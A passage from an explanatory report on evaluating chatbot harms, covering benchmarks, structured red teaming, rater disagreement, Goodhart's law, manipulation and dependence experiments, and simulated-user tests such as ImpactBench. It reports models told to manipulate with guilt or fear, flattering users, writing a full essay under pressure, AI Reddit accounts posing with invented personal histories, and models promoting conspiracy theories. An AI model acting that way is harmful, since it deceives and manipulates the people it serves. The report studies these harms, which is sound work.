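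The researchers chose messages that had already led at least one older model to break a requirement, so 13.8% is a failure rate on difficult messages and doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets such a reply.

The benchmark's main strength is that anyone can see what it counts as a failure and object to it. Some people will object, for example, to the requirement that a chatbot not express emotions, because a pupil who has just failed an exam might welcome some warmth. Huang and colleagues wrote the code after listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, conversations with safety staff at AI companies, and work with lawyers on cases where young people had died by suicide or had sexual relationships with chatbots. They describe the violations as precursors of harm, and accept that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

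The messages are also less representative for the school, because the public version of WildChat excludes conversations identified as coming from minors and so contains mostly adults' messages. Under the code, products should also support time limits and avoid excessive notifications. These might matter a great deal to a 15-year-old, but a test of single replies can't check either.

### Harm as disabled people define it

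Experts wrote the code behind EUDAIMONIA. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft project, the people at risk helped decide what counts as harm.

The team ran five workshops with more than 100 disabled people, who described how chatbots had failed them. Disabled contributors and red-teaming specialists then organised the results into 12 categories of harm, including pity, erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and reinforcing harmful patterns of behaviour. The team dropped any proposed harm that the disabled contributors did not recognise as meaningful, however easy it was to measure.

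The team wrote 175 prompts and put them to three models. Four raters with experience of disability then labelled the 525 replies, with two raters per reply. Eighty-one of the prompts were ordinary questions with no hostile intent, and about one in seven replies to these was harmful. For example, a blind person asked how to cook an egg, and the advice was to touch the hot pan.

Kim and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate speech classifier on the replies. These automated filters flagged 1% and 2% of the replies that the raters had called harmful, and they flagged none outside the stereotyping category.

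The filters worked as designed. They were built to find abusive language and similar content, and advice about a hot pan contains none. A person with agoraphobia who asks what could go wrong outdoors may get a polite, accurate and very long list that feeds the fear. Similarly, a pupil at the school with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask the study assistant twelve times whether her homework really uploaded, and get a confirmation each time. A filter wouldn't flag any single message, and a teacher might not either.

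The study tested only models from 2024 and 2025, used only English prompts, and had only ten or so prompts in several categories. The authors helped define the harms and also served as raters, which could raise the harm rates somewhat. This is a less convincing explanation for why filters missed 98% of the harmful replies.

### Structured red teaming

A fixed list of prompts finds only the failures its writers thought of. Red teaming lets testers adapt as they go, but without guidance they tend to repeat familiar or easy attacks. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to correct this with guided instructions. A program fills in a template with up to five settings: the rule the tester should try to make the model break, how forcefully to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice, and sometimes a demographic group for the model to target. For the study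 assistant, a tester might pose as a pupil who wants help with a story and try to get the assistant to mock a particular group.

In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way. The conversations clustered around gender and race, as the instructions intended. Two earlier efforts with looser instructions had drifted, one towards malicious requests and the other towards passwords and personal data. Because the program combines settings at random, the researchers could also compare combinations afterwards. They found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would predict.

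The researchers made this comparison against old datasets rather than running the two styles of red teaming side by side. They also looked at conversations that real users had flagged as bad, and found mostly advice, code and refusals to answer. None of the red-teaming efforts covered these well.

The second idea in STAR is to match participants to the group an attack targets. Members of that group usually judged the result, and they said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives the outsiders' figure for the two rules together as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the overall gap is uncertain. Matching the attackers to the targeted group made no significant difference. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget should spend it on matching the judges.

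Common practice is narrower than STAR. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, all with a background in computer science. Twenty treated the work as a search through possible prompts and judged success by coverage and the share of attacks that worked. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, which would miss the pupil who discloses something serious and then cheers up, as well as any form of dependence. But most of the interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so large companies may do better.

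### When raters disagree

Every method that uses human judgement needs a way to handle disagreement, usually an average or a majority vote. Suppose ten people rate two of the study assistant's replies from 1 (harmless) to 4 (harmful). Everyone gives the first reply a 2. The second gets a 1 from eight raters and a 4 from the two who grew up with a parent who drank. The averages are 2.0 and 1.6, so the second reply looks safer, and its average doesn't show that the only raters who knew the situation found it harmful.

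There are still good reasons to average ratings. Raters misread instructions and click the wrong box, and averaging cancels many of these mistakes. A developer also has to make a single decision about whether to release the assistant. But not all disagreement is error. *Position*, the paper on why people who label data disagree, cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

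The choice can change a headline figure a lot. In DisaBench, the two raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 replies (27.2%) and both called 67 harmful. The harm rate is 12.8% if only those 67 count, and 40% if one rater's objection is enough. The published figure is 23.6% because a fifth person settled the disputed cases. That person had experience of red teaming but not of disability and, according to Kim and colleagues, flagged fewer of the subtle harms. So the rater least like the people affected had the final word on the most contested replies, even though the project was built on lived experience.

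Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues handled this better. If two raters were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The same matching rules applied to the third rater, and the researchers kept all three ratings in the data. The explanations also showed that some disputes came from unclear instructions. For instance, raters disagreed about whether a prejudiced character in a story breaks a rule against prejudice, which a developer can settle by rewriting the rule.

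*Position* recommends something similar for cases that need a single decision, and compares it to a court that rules by majority and publishes the dissent. That seems right for the school. The developer can report one rate for the release decision, alongside the replies that a minority of raters found seriously harmful. Full transparency isn't always possible, though. The DisaBench team is withholding its individual labels to protect the raters' privacy, which is reasonable with only four raters.

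In DisaBench, each rater gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability. This higher rate of flagging could reflect better judgement or greater sensitivity. If the harm were a burn from a hot pan, the injury itself would show whether a rater was right. With pity or insult, much of the harm lies in how the affected people take the reply, so their judgement deserves extra weight, even though they also disagree among themselves. Agreement between DisaBench's raters was close to chance on pity.

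### Benefits and burdens of participation

Participation has fairly concrete benefits. Disabled contributors identified harms that existing lists of risks had covered only in general terms, and matched raters in STAR were more sensitive to hate speech. The burdens fall mainly on participants, who give up time, may have to read upsetting material about themselves, and can become objects of study if inclusion is handled carelessly. Weidinger and colleagues add that recording sensitive traits can put a community at risk, that fixed categories can distort fluid identities, and that some groups may not want the attention, particularly if inclusion means being watched.

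Sensible working conditions reduce some of this. DisaBench limited rating sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let raters skip material that affected them badly. STAR paid raters for time worked, in line with local living wages, so that nobody earned more by rushing.

Tokenism is harder to prevent. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point to research showing that developers often consult affected communities without giving them any power over decisions or over how to interpret the results. DisaBench's veto partly addresses this by letting disabled contributors strike out a category that meant nothing to them, but nothing in the paper suggests they could stop a product's release. The contributors also came through a network for disabled employees, so people without a job probably had less of a voice.

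Pupils at the school could help define dependence, and they would probably notice signs that adults overlook, such as someone checking the assistant under the table at lunch. But a pupil who already depends on the assistant may see nothing wrong with it, and a 14-year-old should not be rating conversations about self-harm. It might work for pupils to help write the definition and the questionnaire, and for trained adults to rate the worst material. Asking pupils to contribute and then ignoring what they wrote would be worse than not asking them.

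### Goodhart's law

Even a valid measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The law generalizes the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down when governments relied on them for control.

Suppose the developer tests whether the study assistant mentions the counsellor whenever a pupil sounds distressed. At first it does so thoughtfully, in 70% of cases. The developer then trains the model to score higher on this test, and the rate rises to 98% because the assistant now ends sad conversations with the same two sentences about the counsellor. Pupils soon learn to skip them, so the score no longer indicates good support.

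This can happen without bad faith. Bean and colleagues explain that when many developers work to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it, even if nobody trains on its questions. Luck has a similar effect. A developer might use 200 questions to test 20 versions of the assistant, each of which would pass 90% of all possible questions. If chance affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will score about 94%. The developer picks that version and announces an improvement, but its score falls back to about 90% on fresh questions.

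For this reason release tests need to be separate from development tests. The developer can run its development tests every night and tune the model on the results. A different team should run the release test, rarely, using questions that the people training the model have never seen, and should report little more than a pass or a fail. If the assistant fails and the developer repairs those particular failures, the questions have become development material and the next release needs new ones. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping a reserve of unseen questions for every benchmark. They note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems.

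Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer EUDAIMONIA conversations unpublished. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the main set of messages was public, had the fewest violations on both sets, so their progress doesn't come from memorising the public one. Two Claude models fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in the longer conversations.

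New questions protect against overfitting to the old ones, but they can't fix a poor definition. EUDAIMONIA's hidden conversations come from the same source as its public messages, and the same requirements and main judge apply to both. The developer's two sentences about the counsellor would likewise pass any number of secret tests that count mentions of the counsellor. Someone would have to watch pupils use the assistant to find out that they skip the two sentences.

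## Studies with human participants

Watching pupils for an afternoon would probably show that they skip the two sentences about the counsellor. Harms that build up over a term are harder to catch, because they may not be visible on any given afternoon.

### Interaction harm

An interaction harm develops through repeated exchanges between a person and an assistant, and may not be visible in any single reply. Suppose a pupil asks the study assistant how to word an awkward message to a friend. The advice is good, so she asks again the next day, and by spring she can't answer any friend without checking with the assistant first. A rater who judged each reply separately would pass all of them.

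*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways interaction harms arise. Small influences can add up, as when slightly biased advice shapes a long series of hiring decisions. People can become attached to a system that responds warmly every day. Some behaviours, such as a model talking as though it had human desires, start only after a few exchanges.

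They find three faults in the usual tests. First, most tests are static. An evaluator sends one prompt and scores one reply, whereas people talk to an assistant over many turns and days. Second, most tests assume a universal user. Researchers or online workers write the prompts, so the results describe how a model treats people who write like them, but models adjust to whoever seems to be typing. Third, the tests lack construct validity for this kind of harm, because they measure the model's behavior and the harm lies in its effect on the person. For example, finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that the reply changed anyone's mind.

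To address this, they propose building test scenarios around what users want and how users work with the assistant, measuring effects on people directly, and choosing deliberately how far real people take part. They also want evaluators to write down in advance how they suspect a product feature leads to a behaviour and then to an effect on the user. At the school, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations might lead it to ask how things are at home, which might make the pupil feel known and stop telling her friend. The school could then switch the memory off for half the pupils and see whether the effect disappears.

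Ibrahim and colleagues hope that evaluators won't need human participants for every evaluation. Once experiments have confirmed that a behaviour has a certain effect on people, developers could go back to testing for the behaviour alone, which is much cheaper. Whether that works depends on how strongly the behaviour and the effect are correlated.

### Experiments, user research and long-term studies

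In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to conditions, so the groups initially differ only by chance. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the condition caused the difference. Experiments are the best way to find out whether an assistant causes an effect, but only for the conditions that someone thought to compare.

User research is less structured. The counsellor might sit with eight pupils while they revise, watch what they do and ask them about it. If a problem affects one pupil in four, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the eight will show it (1 − 0.75⁸). If it affects one pupil in a hundred, the chance is only about 8%. So user research can discover common problems with few participants, but it is almost useless for estimating how common they are.

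A longitudinal study follows the same people over time. Researchers randomly assign participants in some of these studies but not in others, which greatly affects the conclusions they can draw. For example, a monthly survey of pupils without random assignment couldn't show by itself whether the assistant makes heavy users lonely.

Researchers can also study logs of past conversations to see what people really do, on a larger scale than any experiment allows. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these logs raise serious privacy problems and rarely reveal causes.

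### The manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind ran the largest published test of this kind for interaction harm, on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Manipulation here means influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and lets them weigh it. Manipulation can do harm in two ways. *Process harm* is the wrong done by the attempt itself, because it fails to respect the person's right to think a decision through. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. Suppose a study assistant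 tells a tired pupil that she will let her parents down by going to bed. If she goes to bed anyway, there is process harm but no outcome harm.

Each participant began by marking a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies this might be support for letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

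- A control group turned over flip cards that argued mostly for one side.
- A second group chatted with the model, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- A third group chatted with the model after the researchers had told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants marked their view again, and then had the chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and they could also put money behind their view: by donating part of a $3 bonus, staking an extra dollar on their investment strategy, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. (The sums were similar in pounds and rupees.)

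The paper's raw counts give these percentages. The rows on changed views include only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model:

| Outcome | Flip cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched main fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
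| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the flip cards. The biggest was for people who already leaned towards the fund that the model was promoting. Of those whom the model tried to manipulate, 316 moved at least half the remaining distance towards putting everything in that fund, and 328 didn't. With flip cards, 99 did and 489 didn't:

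odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.76

In health, the same calculation gave 0.73 for the model that had only a covert goal. People were less likely to strengthen their preference after talking to it than after reading the cards (50% against 58%). Neither version of the model had a statistically significant effect on donations, requests for a financial adviser, or either of the actions in the health studies.

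The reversed result has at least two possible explanations. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. A strong control makes any model look weaker by comparison, so the odds ratios for different subjects can't be compared directly.

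The study also had no group that chatted with a neutral model, so the finance result may partly reflect people understanding the two funds better after discussing them, rather than manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of success includes honest persuasion. It is unclear whether moving to the steadier fund would have been bad for anyone, so a changed mind is a rather indirect measure of outcome harm.

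Every outcome differed by country in every subject. In the paper's table of tests, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indians were more likely to sign up or pay in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these tests combined all the conditions, apparently including the flip cards, and the policies and funds were different in India. The tests therefore show that Indian participants responded differently to the whole exercise, but not necessarily that the model affected them differently. Either way, a developer couldn't safely apply British results to Indian users.

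### Medical advice with and without a person

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised study of how 1,298 members of the public made medical decisions. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to work out which conditions might explain it and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The study also compared the people using the models with the models working alone.

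According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), since updated to cover the study, adds that these people were no better than the control group at choosing the right course of action and worse at naming the conditions.

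Much of the gap arose because people gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions they got back. For example, a benchmark question about meningitis would include the stiff neck, but someone with meningitis might type only that they have a terrible headache, because they don't know that the neck matters.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes gaps like this to unstated assumptions more than to bad questions. For example, a test that supplies every symptom rests on the assumption that patients will too. On this view, harder medical questions wouldn't help, and developers should state the assumptions about users behind a score.

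The participants were not ill and nobody acted on the advice, so the study measured decisions rather than effects on health. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about the neck, which could shrink the gap considerably. A developer would need to repeat the comparison with people to find out, because the 94.9% score did not reveal the problem.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

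*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of dependence by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Personal prompts included a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for, and non-personal prompts included a question about how historical events had shaped modern technology.

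Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Heavy use of ChatGPT was still linked to both loneliness and dependence after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but this may only reflect who chose to use it heavily. The adjustment is also imperfect because the starting score for dependence came from a questionnaire after the first week of use, when some people may already have changed.

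The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. After adjusting for amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed, by around a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This goes against the concern that spoken assistants encourage more attachment. However, people with a voice chose to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the experiment itself changed can distort the result. Personal conversations led to a little more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

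Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. If this is also true of pupils, a school that looks for dependence only in conversations about feelings might overlook a pupil who can't start a paragraph without the assistant.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

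Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that place people in persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users stay in one.

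The small figure includes everyone for whom the subject seldom or never came up. This helps make the study realistic, but it also limits what the school can learn from it. Pupils may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, whereas a lonely pupil could bring up her loneliness every night. A shift of 1 point might also matter across a whole electorate.

Large immediate effects may not last, either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again in September 2026. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9. In a separate study of charitable giving, they detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

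### Does a model's behaviour predict its effects?

The manipulation experiments directly tested whether developers can infer harm by counting bad behaviour in a model's replies. An LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency, social pressure, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. Despite this difference, the two groups of participants didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

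Individual cues were no better as a guide. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged another group of people or raised doubts about sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of tests. The model may also have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

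The judge is another weak point. It was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Such errors could hide a real link between cues and effects. The researchers also counted cues only in the policy studies. In health, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of people who switched supplement from 41% to 55%, but without counts we can't tell which cues were responsible.

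The ChatGPT trial is consistent with the policy result. At the same level of use, the people who typed were the most dependent on the chatbot. Typed conversations also contained the most empathy (in 47% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice) and the most reminders of the value of human contact, so evaluators would presumably rate the text version highest.

Behaviour and effects may still be related, and researchers may have counted the wrong behaviour. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which a model talked people out of conspiracy theories. Removing its instruction to persuade made no detectable difference as long as it could still supply facts and counterarguments, and belief still fell by about 12 points. The effect changed markedly only when the model had to argue without evidence or reasoning. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in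 *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model could also talk people *into* conspiracy theories, but much less effectively if its instructions allowed only accurate statements. One of the models they tested, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy, which made it unlikely to convince anyone of one.

A model's behaviour sometimes predicts its effects, but no one can assume this for a particular behaviour without testing it on people. Confirming it once may not be enough, because effects also vary with the subject and perhaps the country. Counting manipulative cues is still worthwhile, since an attempt to make pupils feel guilty wrongs them even if it fails. But evaluators shouldn't treat the count as an estimate of how many pupils the model influences.

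### The rule of three

Suppose the school tries the assistant with 60 pupils for a term and none of them comes to serious harm. How reassuring is that?

If each pupil independently has a probability *p* of harm, the chance that all *n* pupils escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

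Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n participants suffers a harm, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. For 60 pupils the limit is about 5%, so the trial can't rule out a rate that would harm 40 pupils in a school of 800. If none of the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 327. To rule out a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, or 100 among a million users, a developer would need about 30,000 participants with no cases.

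Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the harm never happens without the assistant. Suppose 1 teenager in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given term anyway, and the assistant adds another 1 in 10,000. Any large trial will include some crises, so researchers have to compare groups with and without the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, they would need roughly 1.6 million teenagers in each group.

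The rule also assumes that the researchers notice every case, that the trial lasts as long as the harm takes to develop, and that participants resemble future users. The last assumption is often false. Fang and colleagues' participants were 40 years old on average, so a larger sample of similar people would not establish anything about 15-year-olds.

Experiments with people are good at measuring common effects but almost useless for rare, severe ones. For those, a developer can instead measure a more common precursor, such as pupils saying they would hide their troubles from adults, provided there is evidence that the precursor leads to the harm.

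### Control, realism and paid participants

To isolate a cause, an experimenter has to hold everything else constant, which creates a situation that nobody would meet in ordinary life. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the charities, which the researchers had invented. Real investors can search the web, take time to decide and ask a relative for advice.

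The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this explains a puzzle. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that models beat expert human persuaders in studies, and that every political campaign can use them, but finds no evidence that they persuade people on this scale in the real world. Successful persuasion might be hard to spot from outside, so the missing evidence isn't decisive, but it fits well with the eight-week result.

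Artificial studies probably overstate how persuasive AI assistants are, because they guarantee that people will pay attention. They may understate dependence, since someone who chats for five minutes a day because researchers asked them to is a poor stand-in for a teenager who can't sleep and has nobody else to talk to.

Most of these studies recruit through online platforms that pay people to take part. This is quick, and it made a study of 10,101 people feasible. But people who do surveys for money are used to following instructions, and few are likely to be in the middle of a crisis. Such platforms also generally exclude children. A developer could use one to test whether the study assistant's explanations are clear, but not whether it leads pupils to avoid their friends.

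Longer and larger studies are more informative but cost more. If a developer paid 30,000 people £40 each for four weeks of daily use, the payments alone would be £1.2 million. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. An eight-week study takes several months with recruitment and analysis, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The results would still have some value after the replacement. The finding that patients leave out symptoms is largely about patients, so it will probably still hold for later models. A figure such as 46% changing sides describes only one version of one model. It therefore makes sense to spend the money for long studies on questions about people and product features, and to repeat short experiments when a new model comes out.

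### The ethics of exposing people to harm

The more serious a harm is, the less directly researchers can study it in an experiment, because they can't deliberately make participants dependent or suicidal. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes to a few dollars and used invented funds and supplements. Their experiments could therefore show only the kind of influence that might cause serious harm in other settings.

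The manipulation experiments also raise the problem of deception, because participants thought they were donating to a real charity or testing a real investment platform. An ethics board inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Everyone then received an explanatory video, written information and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. This procedure is careful, but the explanation came only after the deception, and the board is part of the company whose product was being tested.

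Telling participants everything beforehand would avoid the deception but could spoil the measurement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that people are harder to persuade once they know that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The estimated effect of disclosure was to reduce persuasion on all 60 political issues in the study. A common compromise is to warn participants that researchers may withhold some information until the end, and to let them remove their data once they learn what was withheld.

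Explaining a study to participants afterwards doesn't necessarily undo its effect on them. Costello and colleagues deliberately increased people's belief in conspiracy theories they had been unsure about. A later correction reversed the increase on average, but a few people may have gone on believing the theories.

Some researchers have run studies without participants' consent. In an experiment that became public in 2025, a team from the University of Zurich had AI models post comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The users thought they were arguing with humans, and the models posted from some accounts with made-up, painful personal histories. After the forum's moderators objected publicly, the team decided not to publish. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics in those comments. The setting was far more realistic than a paid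 survey because nobody had agreed to take part.

A study at the school would need permission from parents and agreement from the pupils themselves, who must be free to refuse without a teacher minding. The consent form needs care too, because a pupil with trouble at home may not want her parents to wonder why she signed up. The school could reasonably give half the volunteers an assistant without memory, for example, and have the counsellor read the questionnaires each week, with the authority to stop the study. But it would be unreasonable to assign some distressed pupils to a version that sends no alerts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulating the young person in cases like this.

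## Simulated users

A developer can test how the study assistant treats a distressed pupil without involving a real one, by having a second language model play the pupil. Researchers call such models simulated users, and many tests of multi-turn conversation now rely on them.

### How a simulation works

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the assistant ever presents itself as a better friend than the people around a pupil.

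1. The evaluator writes a persona and a goal. The persona might be a 15-year-old who types in lower case, has a history essay due, and has just fallen out with her two closest friends. Her goal is to get help with the essay. The simulator also has a hidden goal, which is to get the assistant to compare itself with her friends. The evaluator can fix some moves in advance, such as mentioning the quarrel in the third message.
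2. A language model plays the pupil. It writes an opening message, reads the assistant's reply, writes the next message, and continues for a set number of turns.
3. An LLM judge reads the transcript and decides whether the assistant did what a written criterion describes.
4. People rate a sample of the same transcripts, and the evaluator checks how often they agree with the judge.

The main attraction of simulated users is their low cost. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report in *SimulatorArena* that 909 conversations between people and chatbots cost around $10,000, or about $11 each, and that simulation cost less than 3% of that. A developer can also run thousands of simulated conversations overnight and test every version of the assistant with the same simulated pupil describing the same quarrel, whereas volunteers recruited next month would be different people. Simulation also lets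 developers test how an assistant responds to vulnerable teenagers without involving real ones.

### ImpactBench

A team led from the MIT Media Lab used this procedure on a large scale for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The researchers converted 26 benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no metrics. Of these, 460 describe something desirable, such as asking a learner guiding questions, and 349 describe something harmful, such as encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from parents. A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, and each scenario had a teenage and an adult version. Ten models went through all of them:

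809 metrics × 3 scenarios × 2 ages × 10 models = 48,540 conversations

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, at 45.9% and 16.3% respectively. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations.

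Overall, models avoided harm 2.7 percentage points more often with teenage personas than with adult ones. But they did 26.7 points worse with teenagers on one metric that matters to a school, offering small steps for the user to try alone. That difference is less reliable than it looks, because each metric has only 30 teenage conversations across all ten models, so 26.7 points equals eight conversations.

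The 47% failure rate comes from conversations in which the simulator had instructions to provoke failures, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots behave harmfully in ordinary conversations. Reviewers from the research team rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample. A single bad reply can also fail a whole conversation. One conversation counted as a failure because GPT-5.6 Terra told a simulated user to turn down a job offer, even though it went back to discussing the pros and cons when challenged. If a model gave a bad reply one time in ten, independently each time, 53% of six-reply conversations would contain no bad replies (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), which happens to be the published figure.

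Longer conversations also give a model more chances to show a desirable behaviour at least once, so some of the gap between 68.7% and 53.1% may come from the scoring. ImpactBench warns that the gap doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful, because the two sets of metrics test different behaviours.

The users in the conversations were simulated, so a model that passes a metric on supporting independence may or may not make real users more independent.

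### How accurate is the judge?

Nineteen outside experts reviewed nine conversations for each of 18 metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, or 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An error rate of one in six can change the results considerably. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, then:

reported pass rate = 5/6 × true rate + 1/6 × (1 − true rate)

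On this assumption, the reported 68.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 78%, and 53.1% to about 55%. The reported rate would be nearly 17% even if models never passed, so the 16.3% for avoiding harm to learning is compatible with a true rate of zero. This correction is rough because the judge's accuracy probably varies between metrics and the experts checked only 18 of the 809. In a separate review, members of the research team disagreed with only 7% of the judge's verdicts, but were unsure about another 13%.

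The experts also disagreed with each other. For four of the metrics, several experts rated the same conversations as a pass, a fail or borderline, and pairs of them gave the same answer between 44% and 73% of the time. Agreement was lowest on whether a model had helped a learner to work through a problem step by step. Some experts distinguished between supporting a learner's reasoning and just listing the steps, and others apparently didn't. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the metric's construct validity is weak.

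Another reason for caution about the rankings is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models under test. It came second on both kinds of metric, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. A judge might give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. Dou and colleagues looked for this bias in five older models and found no evidence of it, so the OpenAI models may have ranked highest because they behaved better. Rescoring a sample with another company's model would help settle the question.

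### Four comparisons with people

How well a simulated pupil can stand in for a real one depends partly on how closely simulated users in general resemble people. Dou and colleagues tested this in maths tutoring and document writing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which a customer, normally played by a language model, asks an AI agent to change an order or a flight booking. Both studies had people play the customer instead. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) repeated an earlier study of when people rely on an AI's answer, with language models in place of the participants.

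| Study | Real people | What the researchers compared | Main result |
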